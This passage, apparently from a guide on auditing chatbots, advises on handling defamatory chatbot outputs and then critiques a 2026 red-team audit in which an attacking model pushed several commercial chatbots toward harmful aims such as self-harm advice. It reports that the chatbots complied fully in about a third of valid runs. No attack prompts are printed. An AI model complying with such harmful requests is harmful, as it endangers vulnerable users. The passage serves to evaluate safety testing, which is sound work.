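Publishing the unredacted answers could spread the accusation. In England, someone who repeats a defamatory claim can be liable even if they attribute it to another source. A chatbot could also retrieve the published page later. Sending the answers to a commercial grading model passes the accusation to another company. The auditor should either get terms that prevent that company from training on the data or run the grading model on their own computer.

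The auditor should label each file as a chatbot's output, note whether the claim is false, and set a deletion date. The auditor may have to postpone deletion until any legal dispute ends, because deleting the files sooner could destroy evidence.

### The McGill audit

The brief by Steel and colleagues, from 25 June 2026, shows how much of such a list a careful public audit can cover. It concerns harmful content such as advice on self-harm, not statements about named people. The researchers tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through both their apps and APIs, and Meta AI only through its app. Of 420 valid runs, 145 (35%) ended with the chatbot complying fully with the harmful request.

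| Item | What the brief contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Target and questions | Ten harmful aims in English and French, with a determined attacker | How often real users act that way |
| Time and version | May–June 2026; the share of app conversations that each model handled | The date and version of each run |
| Access | Free logged-in accounts for the apps; the OpenRouter service for APIs | The place of testing |
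| Grading | The grading models, their settings and the scoring formula | The graders' error rate or their agreement with human reviewers |
| Runs | Three valid runs of each test, and the reasons for discarding others | The results of the discarded runs |
| Plan | A detailed method | Proof that the researchers fixed it in advance |
| Preservation | Conversation excerpts | Hashes, timestamps, and links to full transcripts or code |
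| Funding and notice | Partial funding from Canadian Heritage, a federal department | Whether the providers had notice |

The discarded runs matter most. Steel and colleagues report that only about 58% of attempts were valid. The others were invalid usually because the attacking model had used the wrong language or revealed that it was running a test. That implies roughly 720 attempts, of which about 300 were discarded. The success rate over all attempts would be about 20% if every discarded attack had failed and about 62% if every one had succeeded.

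Neither extreme is likely, but 35% may be too high. An attack ended as soon as it succeeded, whereas one that kept failing could last 20 turns, which gave the attacking model more chances to make a disqualifying mistake. If the chance of such a mistake were 2% per turn, a two-turn success would avoid disqualification 96% of the time and a 20-turn failure only 67%. The gap between Claude's API (2%) and Gemini's (62%) is probably too large for this to explain.

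The brief also contains inconsistencies that a provider's lawyer would find. The researchers report that a separate filter blocked nothing in 60 runs of Claude's app, but elsewhere they say which topics produced most of the app's blocks. They say the accounts had no earlier conversations, but later acknowledge that runs shared accounts and that they could not always turn off memory. They searched the transcripts for signs that one conversation had affected another and found none, but this doesn't rule out a subtler effect.

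The funding is not a reason to dismiss the results either, although the provider would probably raise it because the brief supports a federal bill to regulate chatbots. The researchers disclosed their funding, which most of the reports that Staufer and colleagues scored did not do. The audit cost about $42 in API fees, so a critic could afford to rerun it. Publishing the transcripts would let critics check the discards and the filter blocks without rerunning the audit.
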